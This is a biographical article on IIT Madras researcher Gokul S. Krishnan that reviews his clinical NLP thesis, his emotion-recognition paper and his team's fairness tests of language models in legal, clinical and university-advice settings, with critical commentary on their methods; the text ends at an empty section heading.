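# Gokul S. Krishnan: from clinical text mining to responsible AI research at IIT Madras

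## Education, research posts and current role

Gokul S. Krishnan is an Indian computer scientist who works on health care informatics and on responsible AI, the study of how to make AI systems fair, understandable and safe. He is research director of the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a technical university in Chennai. He was previously a senior research scientist at the centre, according to CeRAI's profile page *Gokul S Krishnan*.

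Much of his work is in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that treats human language as data. His doctoral research used clinical notes, the free text that nurses and doctors write about a patient, to predict death and disease. At CeRAI, he and his colleagues test the bias and trustworthiness of language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. He also contributes to policy reports and to training for government officials.

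### Degrees

Krishnan earned a B.Tech in computer science and engineering at the College of Engineering Chengannur, in Kerala, under Cochin University of Science and Technology. At that stage, he was drawn to building software. He wrote ten applications for BlackBerry's phone system, three of which the company featured, and in 2012 he attended its developer conference in Thailand, as Jain (2022) recounts in *Meet Dr Gokul S. Krishnan*. The IT company TCS offered him a job in his final year, but he chose academic work.

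He then did an M.Tech in the same subject at VIT University in Vellore, Tamil Nadu. His master's thesis was on web semantics, which concerns describing web content so that software can work with its meaning. In 2015 he presented his first international conference paper, in Cambridge, and Jain credits that trip with turning him further towards research. Near the end of the degree he applied for doctoral programmes and skipped the campus job interviews.

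He did his doctorate in information technology at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka (NITK), Surathkal, under Sowmya Kamath S., whose laboratory worked on computing for health care. His thesis, dated September 2020, is about clinical decision support systems, software that gives health staff predictions or advice based on patient data.

Kamath was Krishnan's main collaborator in these years. The computer science bibliography dblp lists sixteen entries for Krishnan from 2018 to 2021, and Kamath co-authored all but one, a paper on predicting the winners of fantasy cricket contests. Tushaar Gangavarapu and Aditya Jayasimha also appear repeatedly as co-authors, mostly on the papers about nursing notes.

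### Postdoctoral work at IIT Madras

Krishnan had hoped for a postdoctoral fellowship abroad, but the Covid-19 pandemic ended that plan. He instead joined the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and AI (RBCDSAI) at IIT Madras, which dates to August 2017 according to its publication page *Gokul S. Krishnan*. According to RBCDSAI's staff page *Gokul S Krishnan*, he was a postdoctoral fellow there from 2020 to 2022, supervised by Balaraman Ravindran and Gitakrishnan Ramadurai, and worked on machine learning, natural language processing and emergency medical services. By October 2022, when Jain wrote the profile, Krishnan had become a research scientist at the centre.

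Some of this work was for the Tamil Nadu government. During the second wave of the pandemic, he served briefly on a pilot data analytics team that IIT Madras supplied to the state's Covid-19 war room. He also worked under Ramadurai on a longer project to improve ambulance allocation, with the Tamil Nadu Health Systems Project and the 108 Ambulance service.

In a related paper, *Automated Incident Location Identification for EMS from Ambulance Geospatial Data*, Nandita, Zampani and colleagues used ambulances' recorded GPS paths to identify where emergencies happened. Analysts need these locations to judge how well an ambulance service performs or to plan where vehicles should wait. In India, callers describe the place in words, and the service stores the description without map coordinates, but most ambulances carry GPS.

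Their system clusters the GPS readings and then applies a distance rule to pick out the incident. A parked ambulance produces a cluster of readings in one spot, and since a single trip may include several stops, the rule is presumably there to separate the patient's location from the others. In a manual check, the system was right 87.14% of the time. That figure combines several levels of precision, so it does not translate directly into a typical error in metres. This may not matter much for studying where calls come from across a city, but it would matter more for measuring the response time to a particular address.

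The paper appeared at a joint Indian data science conference in 2022. Krishnan was the third of five authors, and Ramadurai and Ravindran were the last two.

### The NIST visit and Line Conversation Graphs

Krishnan was next a guest researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards laboratory, in Maryland. He was there in or very close to June 2023. In a news item, RBCDSAI reported that he was visiting NIST and had spoken to the news agency ANI about an event at the US National Science Foundation attended by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the US first lady, Jill Biden. The foundation's director spoke at the event on 21 June 2023, the date on his *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by NSF Director Sethuraman Panchanathan* (2023). RBCDSAI still described Krishnan as its research scientist, so he seems to have kept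 his post in Chennai during the visit.

The main published result of this connection is *LineConGraphs*, a paper on recognising emotions in conversation. Three of its six authors, Sarala Padi, Craig Greenberg and Ram Sriram, work at NIST. Dinesh Manocha is at the University of Maryland, and Ravindran and Krishnan are at IIT Madras. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2023 (Krishnan, Padi and colleagues, 2023) and later in the journal IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing (Krishnan, Padi and colleagues, 2025).

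The task is to label each utterance in a conversation transcript with an emotion. Many earlier systems gave the model the speakers' identities and a long stretch of the conversation, sometimes all of it. Krishnan and colleagues objected that a system in real use will have to handle new speakers, and that a long context may confuse the model more than it helps.

Their alternative represents a conversation as a graph in which each utterance is a node linked to the utterances immediately before and after it. Each node also has a link to itself, so that an utterance's own content counts towards its label. The graph does not identify speakers or link separate conversations.

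Each node then needs content. The researchers passed every utterance through EmoBERTa, an existing language model for emotion recognition, which turns it into a list of numbers. A graph neural network takes over from there and updates each node's list by mixing in the lists of its neighbours. They tried two kinds. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one layer computes

$$X^1 = \hat{A}X^0W^0$$

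where $X^0$ holds the utterances' lists of numbers, one per row, $\hat{A}$ records which utterances have links (scaled by how many links each has), and $W^0$ is a set of weights that the network learns. The graph structure alone fixes how much each neighbour contributes. A graph attention network (GAT) learns that as well:

$$X_i^1 = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}W^0X_j^0$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of utterance $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that utterance $i$ gives to neighbour $j$. The shares for each utterance add up to 1. Both networks have two layers. The second layer produces a score for each emotion, and the emotion with the highest score becomes the label. Because information moves one link per layer, a label can depend on utterances up to two positions away, although the graph links each utterance only to the previous and next ones.

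The researchers evaluated the model on two datasets, using only the text of each. MELD consists of 13,708 utterances from the television series *Friends*, labelled with seven emotions. IEMOCAP has recordings of ten speakers in five sessions, from which the team used six emotions. They trained on the first four sessions and tested on the fifth, whose two speakers were not in the training data. The results are F-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, which combine the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. Each result is an average over the emotions, weighted by how common each one is.

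| Model | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, every utterance linked to every other | 51.70 | 46.84 |
| GCN, line graph | 63.89 | 68.18 |
| GCN, line graph with sentiment shift | 60.62 | 74.37 |
| GAT, every utterance linked to every other | 63.97 | 74.43 |
| GAT, line graph | 64.58 | 76.50 |
| GAT, line graph with sentiment shift | 63.52 | 76.28 |

On MELD, the best model scores well above earlier work. The reported improvement of 10.70 points is relative to a system that scored 65.8. The strongest earlier system in the paper's comparison, SKIER, scored 67.39, which still leaves a large lead of about 9 points. The line graph adds only 2 points, since the attention network already reaches 74.43 when every utterance is linked to every other. Most of the lead must therefore come from the attention mechanism and the EmoBERTa features, which both versions share.

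The short context helps the simpler network, the GCN, far more, raising its score by 21 points on MELD and 12 on IEMOCAP. This makes sense because a GCN cannot learn to give some neighbours more weight than others, so a long conversation obscures the utterance in question. An attention network can learn to ignore most of its input. The case against long context is therefore strong for GCNs but rather weak for the attention network, which performed best.

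On IEMOCAP the result is closer to a tie, at 64.58 against 64.18 for DialogGCN, an earlier system. A gap that small could easily vanish on a second training run. In the abstract, the authors claim to outperform the state of the art on both datasets, but in the body of the paper they more cautiously call the IEMOCAP performance "comparable". Several other systems scored higher. Some used audio and video, and some used a random split of the data, which lets the same speakers appear in both training and testing. The authors are right that such comparisons are unfair to their model.

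The rows with "sentiment shift" add information about whether the tone changes between positive, neutral and negative from one utterance to the next. This raised the GCN's score by 6 points on MELD and lowered it by 3 on IEMOCAP. MELD comes with sentiment labels, but the researchers had to generate IEMOCAP's with another model, and they suspect that errors in those labels caused the drop. If so, the MELD gain is a poor guide to real use, where nobody supplies the labels in advance. The attention network did slightly worse with the extra information on both datasets.

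On MELD, it errs mostly by labelling disgust, fear and sadness as neutral, and neutral utterances make up nearly half of the test set. Fear and sadness are presumably among the most important emotions to detect in the health care uses that the paper mentions.

### The Centre for Responsible AI

CeRAI opened while Krishnan was still at RBCDSAI. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, RBCDSAI launched the centre, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state, inaugurated it on 27 April 2023. Google had joined as a member by mid-May, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023).

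The centre describes itself as "virtual" and interdisciplinary. Its technical research aims to make AI models fair, understandable and safe. It also analyses AI regulation and trains people from primary school children to senior executives. One of its stated ambitions, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*, is to become the body that recommends guidelines and policies for responsible AI in India. The director of IIT Madras, V. Kamakoti, released the centre's *A Frugal AI Framework for India* in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026).

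Ravindran has headed CeRAI from the start. He also heads RBCDSAI and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI, according to CeRAI's page *Balaraman Ravindran*. The school, which now includes CeRAI, dates from 2024, according to WSAI's page *Gokul S Krishnan*. Krishnan has therefore worked with the same senior colleague since 2020 under several institutional names, and his move from RBCDSAI to CeRAI may have changed his affiliation more than his daily work. He was already working on responsible AI in 2022, when Jain profiled him.

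He appears to have moved from RBCDSAI to CeRAI in the second half of 2023, since his affiliation was RBCDSAI around the time of the June event and CeRAI on the December preprint. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar et al., 2024) lists him as a research scientist in July 2024. Press features from 2025, collected on his website under *Interviews & Features*, describe him as a senior research scientist. He was promoted to research director after those features, and CeRAI listed him in that post in 2026. His institutional profiles list no teaching post or courses.

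Krishnan has continued to work on health care. CeRAI lists fifteen projects under his name and labels five of them "Healthcare", including one on fairness in medical language models and one on explaining a model's medical predictions in plain language. His colleagues are largely new. Ravindran is a co-author of every paper from 2022 onwards in dblp's list, which runs to April 2024. At CeRAI Krishnan has worked most often with Krithi Shailya and Sowmya S. Sundaram on the technical side, and with Geetha Raju on several of the policy projects. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru co-wrote the work on Indian law, and Sriraam Natarajan co-wrote the work on stereotypes. Ameen Jauhar and Aditya Phalnikar, of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, wrote with him on public participation in AI. In 2025 Krishnan published a paper on how language models handle unanswerable questions. Two of his co-authors, Sanjay Bankapur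 and Manjunath K. Vanahalli, had worked with him on the fantasy cricket paper five years before.

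## Doctoral research on predicting death and disease from hospital records

Software that predicts patient outcomes usually needs tables of readings, which many hospitals lack. Krishnan illustrates the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Predictive Analytics Based Integrated Framework for Intelligent Healthcare Applications* (2020), with three imaginary hospitals. Hospital A keeps paper files, as many rural hospitals do. Hospital B, typical of big cities in developed countries, stores its data in structured form. Hospital C, typical of smaller cities and towns in developing countries, has computers, but its doctors and nurses mostly type free text.

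To produce Hospital B's tables, trained staff have to read the notes and convert them into standard values and codes, which takes time and introduces mistakes. Krishnan cites an estimate that coding errors and efforts to reduce them cost about $25 billion a year in the United States. A clinical decision support system for Hospital C would have to read the notes directly, which would also save the time spent on conversion.

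Nearly all the patient data in the thesis nevertheless comes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from one hospital in Boston. It covers 46,520 intensive-care patients and includes both tables and notes. This was a sensible choice for a doctoral student, since the database is large and other researchers can repeat the work. However, a Boston intensive-care unit is very different from Hospital C. The experiments can show that notes contain useful information, but not that the same models would work on notes from a district hospital in Karnataka, where staff write differently and treat different illnesses.

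### GA-ELM: choosing laboratory tests to predict death

The first experiments use structured data, as Hospital B would. Intensive-care doctors often estimate a patient's risk of death with a severity score, a fixed formula that combines readings and test results. The SAPS-II score needs 17 values, OASIS needs 10 and SOFA needs 6. Doctors must wait for the results, so Krishnan wanted to know how few tests would be enough.

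His main answer is GA-ELM, which combines a genetic algorithm (GA) with a simple neural network called an extreme learning machine (ELM). The data covered 31,691 patients over 15 and their first stay in intensive care. For each patient there were 573 laboratory tests and five other facts, such as age and first diagnosis. The method then works as follows:

1. The genetic algorithm generates random subsets of the 578 variables.
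2. It trains the network on each subset and measures how well the network separates patients who died from those who survived.
3. It creates new subsets by combining parts of existing ones and making occasional random changes.
4. It keeps the new subsets if they predict better, and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds.

Krishnan set the algorithm to finish with ten variables. This involves training the network many times over, so the network has to be fast. An ordinary neural network adjusts all its weights through many small corrections. An ELM gives its hidden layer random weights and never changes them, so only the output weights remain to be found. If $H$ contains the outputs of the 50 hidden nodes for every patient, and $T$ contains the known outcomes, training means finding the weights $\beta$ that come closest to satisfying

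$$H\beta = T$$

A standard least-squares calculation does this in one step.

The ten variables it selected were all laboratory tests: platelet count, red blood cells, haematocrit, sodium, chloride, bicarbonate, base excess, urea nitrogen, anion gap and a clotting time. Some of these provide overlapping information. For example, laboratories calculate the anion gap from sodium, chloride and bicarbonate.

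Krishnan's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. GA-ELM reached 0.80, against 0.72 for SAPS-II, 0.67 for APS-III, 0.64 for OASIS and 0.62 for SOFA. The thesis describes this as an improvement of 11–29%, which is relative to the older scores; the absolute gain is 0.08 to 0.18. The same network scored 0.74 with all 578 variables, so choosing variables seems to have helped.

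However, the way Krishnan filled gaps in the data casts doubt on these results. Few patients had every test, so he replaced each missing value with the median for that test, calculated separately for patients who lived and patients who died. The filled-in values therefore carry information about the outcome. A model could learn to predict death from one particular sodium value only because it was the median filled in for patients who died. The genetic algorithm may even have favoured tests with many missing values, since those would reveal the most about the outcome. In practice, a doctor could not know which median to use, because the patient's outcome would still be unknown. The thesis does not report how many values were missing for the ten chosen tests, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.80 is due to the filled-in values.

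The comparison with severity scores has another weakness. About 39% of the patients are counted as having died, far more than would be expected during a hospital stay. The database's death flag probably includes deaths after discharge. OASIS, at least, estimates the risk of death in hospital, so it may have been tested on an outcome it was not designed to predict.

### Predicting death from ECG reports and nursing notes

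Krishnan then turned to models that use text, most of which rely on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Software learns these lists from a large body of text, and words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers. Averaging the lists for all the words in a note gives one list for the whole note, which a prediction model can use.

In *A Supervised Learning Approach for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Krishnan and Kamath applied this idea to written reports of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. According to the thesis, they converted the first report for each of 34,159 patients into 100 numbers and fed these to an ELM. The model's AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for SAPS-II.

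That result is almost certainly an artefact. Before training, the researchers sorted the reports into two clusters by their wording. They then kept only the survivors from one cluster and only the deaths from the other, discarding the remaining patients as anomalous. To predict death, a model then only has to recognise which cluster a report came from, using the same numbers that defined the clusters. (The sizes of the training and validation sets in the thesis add up to the survivors and deaths that the text says were discarded, but the problem is the same either way.) A hospital could not filter new patients this way because their outcomes are still unknown.

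A second study compared five ways of producing word embeddings, using 223,556 nursing notes from 5,376 patients. The choice made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.873. Krishnan preferred Word2Vec's skip-gram version, which learns by predicting the words around a given word. It scored 0.872 and trained in about a third of the time taken by the top-scoring method. SAPS-II scored 0.691 on the same patients.

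This is more believable than the ECG result, but the notes may contain too much information about the outcome. Krishnan used only each patient's first admission, but he mentions no time limit within it. A sample nursing note in the thesis records that the patient "was made DNR/CMO tonight", meaning that staff would not attempt resuscitation and would give comfort care only. A model that uses such a note is relying on a decision that doctors and family have already made. Testing early warning would require restricting the model to early notes, such as those from the first day.

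### Predicting disease from radiology and physician notes

The disease models predict ICD-9 code groups, broad classes of diagnoses such as respiratory or digestive disease. A patient can belong to several groups, so the models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. Hospitals already assign ICD-9 codes for billing, so Krishnan could use the existing codes as training labels.

He reports AUROC again, along with two measures that concentrate on the true cases. The F-score, familiar from the emotion-recognition work, balances precision (flagged cases that are right) and recall (true cases found) as follows:

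$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

AUPRC summarises the trade-off between precision and recall as the threshold for flagging a case changes. It depends heavily on how common the cases are. If 5% of patients have a disease, random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.05, while the AUROC is still 0.5.

Krishnan used 194,744 radiology reports to predict disease. In *Ontology-driven Text Feature Modeling for Disease Prediction using Unstructured Radiological Notes*, Krishnan and Kamath argue for working from text because few hospitals in developing countries have structured records. Their model combines word embeddings with a list of the medical terms in each report. In the thesis, it scored an AUROC of 0.84 and an AUPRC of 0.74. A later version used particle swarm optimisation, a search method, to cut 400 text features to 209, and scored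 0.86 and 0.77. The same network had already reached 0.85 and 0.75 with all 400 features, so the smaller set improved the scores by only 0.01 and 0.02.

The physician-note model did best, with an AUROC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.85 on 141,209 notes. In *Hybrid Text Feature Modeling for Disease Group Prediction using Unstructured Physician Notes*, Krishnan and Kamath (2019) built it by combining two sets of word embeddings, one trained on the notes and one pretrained on biomedical articles and Wikipedia. A baseline that weighted words and short phrases by frequency scored 0.87 and 0.81, so most of the predictive power evidently came from the notes themselves.

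In the thesis, Krishnan compares all three models with an earlier system by Purushotham and colleagues that used structured data and scored 0.77 and 0.60. He concludes that text predicts better than structured data. The comparison is loose for the first radiology model and the physician-note model because the patients and the numbers of records differed. It is closer for the particle-swarm model, because Krishnan rebuilt the earlier study's set of 35,849 admissions. The model scored 0.85 and 0.76 on their radiology reports. But the way he calculated the scores is a problem for all three models. He compared predicted and actual disease groups within each note, and some groups are extremely common. Circulatory disease applies to 78% of the radiology reports and pregnancy to 0.3%. A model that ignored the text and ranked the groups by how common they are would therefore score fairly well.

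The labels are also imprecise because MIMIC-III links diagnoses to a hospital admission rather than a particular report, so a chest X-ray report may carry the label for a skin disease. Krishnan acknowledges this and suggests it may have lowered the scores.

### TAGS: merging repetitive nursing notes

Nurses write many notes about the same patient, and they often copy earlier text and add a line. TAGS, which Krishnan developed with Gangavarapu, Jayasimha and Kamath, tries to remove the repetition before prediction. It compares two notes $a$ and $b$ by finding the closest match in $b$ for each word in $a$, then averaging:

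$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{k}\max_{l}\,\text{Jaro}(a_k,b_l)$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of words in $a$, and Jaro measures how closely two words match in spelling, so typing errors affect the comparison less. If the similarity is at least 0.825, TAGS deletes the older note. Otherwise it joins the two. This produces one long document per patient, in which each word is weighted by how often it appears and how distinctive it is.

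With logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, TAGS reached an AUPRC of 0.648 on 6,532 patients, slightly above the 0.638 it reached without the similarity step, which removes near-duplicates. Logistic regression did better than most of the more complicated alternatives the team tried.

### FarSight: learning from later diagnoses

Gangavarapu, Krishnan, Kamath and the physician Jayakumar Jeganathan took a different approach in *FarSight* (2021), which keeps every nursing note separate and labels each one with all the diagnosis groups from the patient's admission. They hoped a model would learn to connect early symptoms with diseases that doctors identify later.

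An invented case shows how this works. On her first day in intensive care, a woman has a fever and a cough, and the nurse writes "febrile, productive cough, SOB". By the end of the stay, doctors have diagnosed pneumonia, a blood infection and kidney failure. FarSight takes the first-day note through these steps:

1. It labels the note with three groups: respiratory, infectious and genitourinary disease. The last label applies even though the nurse wrote nothing about the kidneys.
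2. Software cleans the text and expands abbreviations, so that "SOB" becomes "shortness of breath".
3. A topic model summarises the note as 100 numbers. Each number shows how strongly the note matches a topic, meaning a set of words that tend to occur together.
4. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each of 19 diagnosis groups. It might give 0.9 for respiratory disease, 0.7 for infection and 0.3 for genitourinary disease.
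5. During training, the low figure for genitourinary disease counts as an error, and the network adjusts its weights to raise it.

If many patients with similar first notes later develop kidney trouble, the network should learn to warn of it. Krishnan accepts in the thesis that this works only when the early symptoms and the later disease are related. A sore throat may lead to a fever, for example, but it is little help in predicting leukaemia.

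The topic model in step 3 is non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts from a large table $M$ of word weights, with a row for each word and a column for each note, and approximates it with two smaller tables:

$$M \approx WH^{T}$$

$W$ describes the topics in terms of words, and $H$ describes the notes in terms of topics. No entry can be negative, so each note is a sum of topics, which makes the topics easier to interpret.

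The table compares FarSight's best results with those for methods that combine each patient's notes into one record.

| Method | Records | Accuracy | F-score | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarSight, neural network | 140,792 notes | 0.834 | 0.760 | 0.717 | 0.819 |
| Simple merging, neural network | 6,532 patients | 0.807 | 0.674 | 0.623 | 0.771 |
| Simple merging, logistic regression | 6,532 patients | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.638 | 0.780 |
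| TAGS, logistic regression | 6,532 patients | 0.824 | 0.698 | 0.648 | 0.787 |

FarSight scores better than merging on every measure, but the comparison is not fair. FarSight's network had over 20 times as many training examples, and the tests also differed, since a patient with 100 notes counts 100 times under FarSight and once under merging.

A more serious concern is that notes about the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Krishnan used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the records into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The thesis does not mention keeping a patient's notes together. Patients have about 22 notes each on average, so with a random split, the training data would contain about 17 other notes from the same patient as a typical test note. All of them would have the same labels as the test note, and many would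 have nearly the same wording, as the work on TAGS shows. The network could then score well by matching test notes to patients in the training data. Merged records avoid this problem because each patient appears only once. This overlap may explain some or even all of FarSight's lead over merging, which could be tested by repeating the experiment with a split by patient.

Even with a clean split, FarSight's scores would not establish the main claim, that it detects disease early. They average over all notes, including those from the end of a stay, when the diagnosis may already be in the text. Scores for first-day notes alone would be a much better test.

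### MDSHA: public health from tweets

The last model in the thesis, the Multi-task Deep Social Health Analyzer (MDSHA), uses Twitter posts instead of hospital records. It classifies posts by whether someone intends to get a flu vaccine, whether they have had one, and whether they are depressed. It combines word frequencies, word embeddings and topics, and uses particle swarm optimisation to choose the number of topics for each task.

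In the abstract, Krishnan credits the approaches in the thesis with "superior performance", but MDSHA's results are mixed. On vaccine intent, it had an F-score of 0.84, against 0.82 for earlier work. On whether people had received the vaccine, it scored 0.86 against 0.81 on one dataset but 0.91 against 0.93 on another. Krishnan acknowledges the lower result in the discussion. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Krishnan searched over many numbers of topics and reported the best score, which alone could easily produce a gain of 0.02.

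### Distance from clinical use

All the hospital studies are retrospective, meaning the models predicted outcomes already in the database. Krishnan did not run a trial in which doctors saw the predictions while treating patients, so the thesis's claims about saving lives, time and money are untested. A related patent application, filed in 2019, became public in 2022.

The thesis opens with a list of five obstacles to such systems: the volume and variety of the data, its poor quality, changes over time, the complexity of medicine, and models whose outputs cannot be explained. The list omits unequal accuracy across groups of patients. The main results are averages over all patients, so they could look good even if a model worked badly for women or older patients. Krishnan took up fairness only later, at IIT Madras.

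The methods are now mostly of historical interest. By 2022, researchers were predicting disease and death with language models pretrained on large collections of biomedical and clinical text. One such study, *How Long Is Enough?* (2022), used Hong Kong hospital records and standard English-language test sets. It found that giving a model notes from a longer period usually improved its predictions, up to a limit that depended on what it was predicting. FarSight's network, by contrast, processes one note at a time.

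## Tests of bias and trustworthiness in language models

At CeRAI, Krishnan moved from building prediction models to testing language models built by others. He and his colleagues often ask a model the same question many times, changing one detail, such as the person's religion, to check whether the answer changes. The models are small and openly available, with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models have replaced most of them, so the test methods now matter more than the scores.

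Researchers define fairness in several ways. Group fairness compares results across groups, for instance whether men and women get a "yes" equally often. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Counterfactual fairness requires the answer to stay the same when only a trait such as gender changes. Most of the CeRAI tests come closest to counterfactual fairness, whatever the authors call it.

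### Legal judgments

*InSaAF* (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, two models Meta released in 2023, apply Indian law in the same way to people from different groups. Krishnan was the sixth of ten authors, and the paper appeared at JURIX 2024, a conference on legal information systems.

Each prompt contains a section of the Indian Penal Code, a person with a stated identity, and something the person did. The model must say whether the law applies. One prompt gives the section on murder and says that Prabodh, a Marathi man, has planted a tree in a garden, so the correct answer is no. The researchers repeated the case for every other identity of the same type. They used 32 regional identities, 7 castes, 6 religions and 2 genders, along with 15 sections of the code and about 100 actions, a quarter of them innocent. This produced about 74,000 prompts.

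A model counts as fair on a case only if it gives the same answer for every identity. The share of cases that pass is the Relative Fairness Score (RFS). A model that always answers no would get a perfect RFS, so the Legal Safety Score (LSS) combines it with the F-score, the accuracy measure from Krishnan's doctoral work:

$$LSS_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{RFS \times F_1}{RFS + \beta^2 F_1}$$

Here $F_1$ is the F-score, and a larger $\beta$ gives fairness more weight. The researchers set $\beta$ to 1, which makes the score a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers.

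Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges 1,000 cases, each repeated for the 32 regional identities. In 900 cases all 32 answers agree, so the RFS is 0.9. If the F-score is 0.6, then

$$LSS_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.72$$

A second model with an RFS of 0.6 and an F-score of 0.9 would also get 0.72. It is usually right, but in 40% of cases its answer depends on where the person comes from, whereas the first model treats people alike but often misapplies the law. Anyone choosing between them would need both the RFS and the F-score.

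In the real test, LLaMA-2 answered "no" to almost everything. This made it very consistent, but its F-score and Legal Safety Score were both close to zero. The original LLaMA did better. The paper plots most of these scores without listing exact values.

The rule that every answer must agree makes it hard to compare traits. If a model gave a stray answer to 1% of prompts at random, it would pass about 98% of the gender cases but only 72% of the regional ones. The researchers also changed the person's name along with the religion or gender, and they describe no control that swaps names within one group. Some answers may therefore have changed because of the name rather than the group.

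The team then fine-tuned both models by training them further on examples of the task. One set of examples included the identities, while the other left them out and replaced the name with "X". The second approach borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. Both sets raised the Legal Safety Score of both models and worked about equally well. This makes sense because the correct answer in this test never depends on identity, so a model that learns to apply the law correctly also becomes consistent. Partway through training, however, LLaMA's F-score dropped sharply while its fairness rose.

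The researchers built the test cases the same way as the training examples, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the models would handle a real case file. Later work on Indian law has used newer models and harder tasks. For *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five certified advocates compared exam answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 with those of a top human candidate, without knowing which were which.

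### Clinical decisions and university advice

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on which Krishnan was the third of five authors, does something similar with hospital cases. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database in his thesis. The groups are American rather than Indian: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, each combined with male, female and intersex. Another version omits race and gender, which makes 13 versions of each case.

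The models made two yes-or-no decisions. One was whether an emergency patient needed immediate attention (1,020 test cases), and the other was whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers (273 test cases). The researchers tested Mistral-7B, from 2023, and BioMistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and BioLlama3-8B, from 2024. They examined the probability each model gave to "yes", and they looked for three kinds of harm:

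- **Allocational harm** means that some groups get consistently higher or lower probabilities. One measure covers this.
- **Stability harm** means that predictions are less dependable for some groups. One measure compares how widely each group's predictions vary, and another compares how far they move from the version without race and gender.
- **Latent harm** covers subtler patterns. One measure compares the full spread of predictions, and another checks whether race and gender matter more as the probability of "yes" rises.

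The paper gives an invented example of why averages are not enough. Two groups of similar patients both have an average predicted probability of 0.70, but the predictions range from 0.68 to 0.72 in one group and from 0.45 to 0.95 in the other. Comparing the averages reveals no difference, although the model is far less dependable for the second group.

Each of the five measures gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly fair:

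$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} I(c)\,s_c$$

$C$ is the set of comparisons between groups, and $s_c$ is the size of the difference in comparison $c$. $I(c)$ is 1 if the difference is statistically significant and 0 otherwise. Some measures average two such sets of comparisons. The mFARM score is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product), so one low score reduces it sharply. Because differences that are not significant count as zero, a small test set can make a model look fairer than it is, which may have happened on the opioid task.

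A final score, the Fairness-Accuracy Balance (FAB), is the harmonic mean of mFARM and accuracy. The table gives the emergency results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | mFARM before | mFARM after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FAB before | FAB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLlama3 | 0.847 | 0.883 | 0.492 | 0.738 | 0.623 | 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.690 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.742 | 0.660 | 0.681 |
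| Mistral | 0.916 | 0.675 | 0.513 | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| BioMistral | 0.474 | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.737 | 0.492 | 0.728 |

Mistral's FAB score rose even though its fairness fell by about a quarter. (One table in the paper gives its original fairness as 0.716, but only 0.916 fits the FAB score.) In the authors' defence, Mistral's original accuracy was no better than guessing, since half the cases call for a "yes", and a model that barely distinguishes between patients can easily look fair. The fine-tuned version is more useful, but a hospital that saw only the FAB score would not know that fairness had fallen. Across both tasks, fine-tuning raised accuracy in all eight comparisons but fairness in only four, so the authors' claim that the two goals are "mutually reinforcing" is too strong.

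The original models also became much less fair when they had less information. When prompts gave only the patient's age and main complaint, every model's mFARM score fell on both tasks, and Qwen's fell from 0.690 to 0 on the emergency task. This is worrying because staff may know little else when a patient arrives. However, the study measured the models' answers to prompts, not the care patients received. A doctor might overrule a biased suggestion or fail to notice it, so finding out how often patients were worse off would require a study in a hospital.

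*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues), a paper for the IJCNLP-AACL 2025 conference with Krishnan as third of four authors, applied the method to university advice. The researchers created 360 imaginary students from 40 nationalities, three economic classes and three gender categories, and collected over 25,000 recommendations from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Depending on the model, 52–80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. Both countries have many highly ranked universities, which may justify some of this. The gender pattern is harder to justify, because the models steered women towards social sciences, men towards engineering and computer science, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work, although the basic prompt gave no academic interests. The researchers also scored how accessible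 each university was, using the distance between capital cities as a stand-in for barriers such as cost and visas. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### Indian stereotypes

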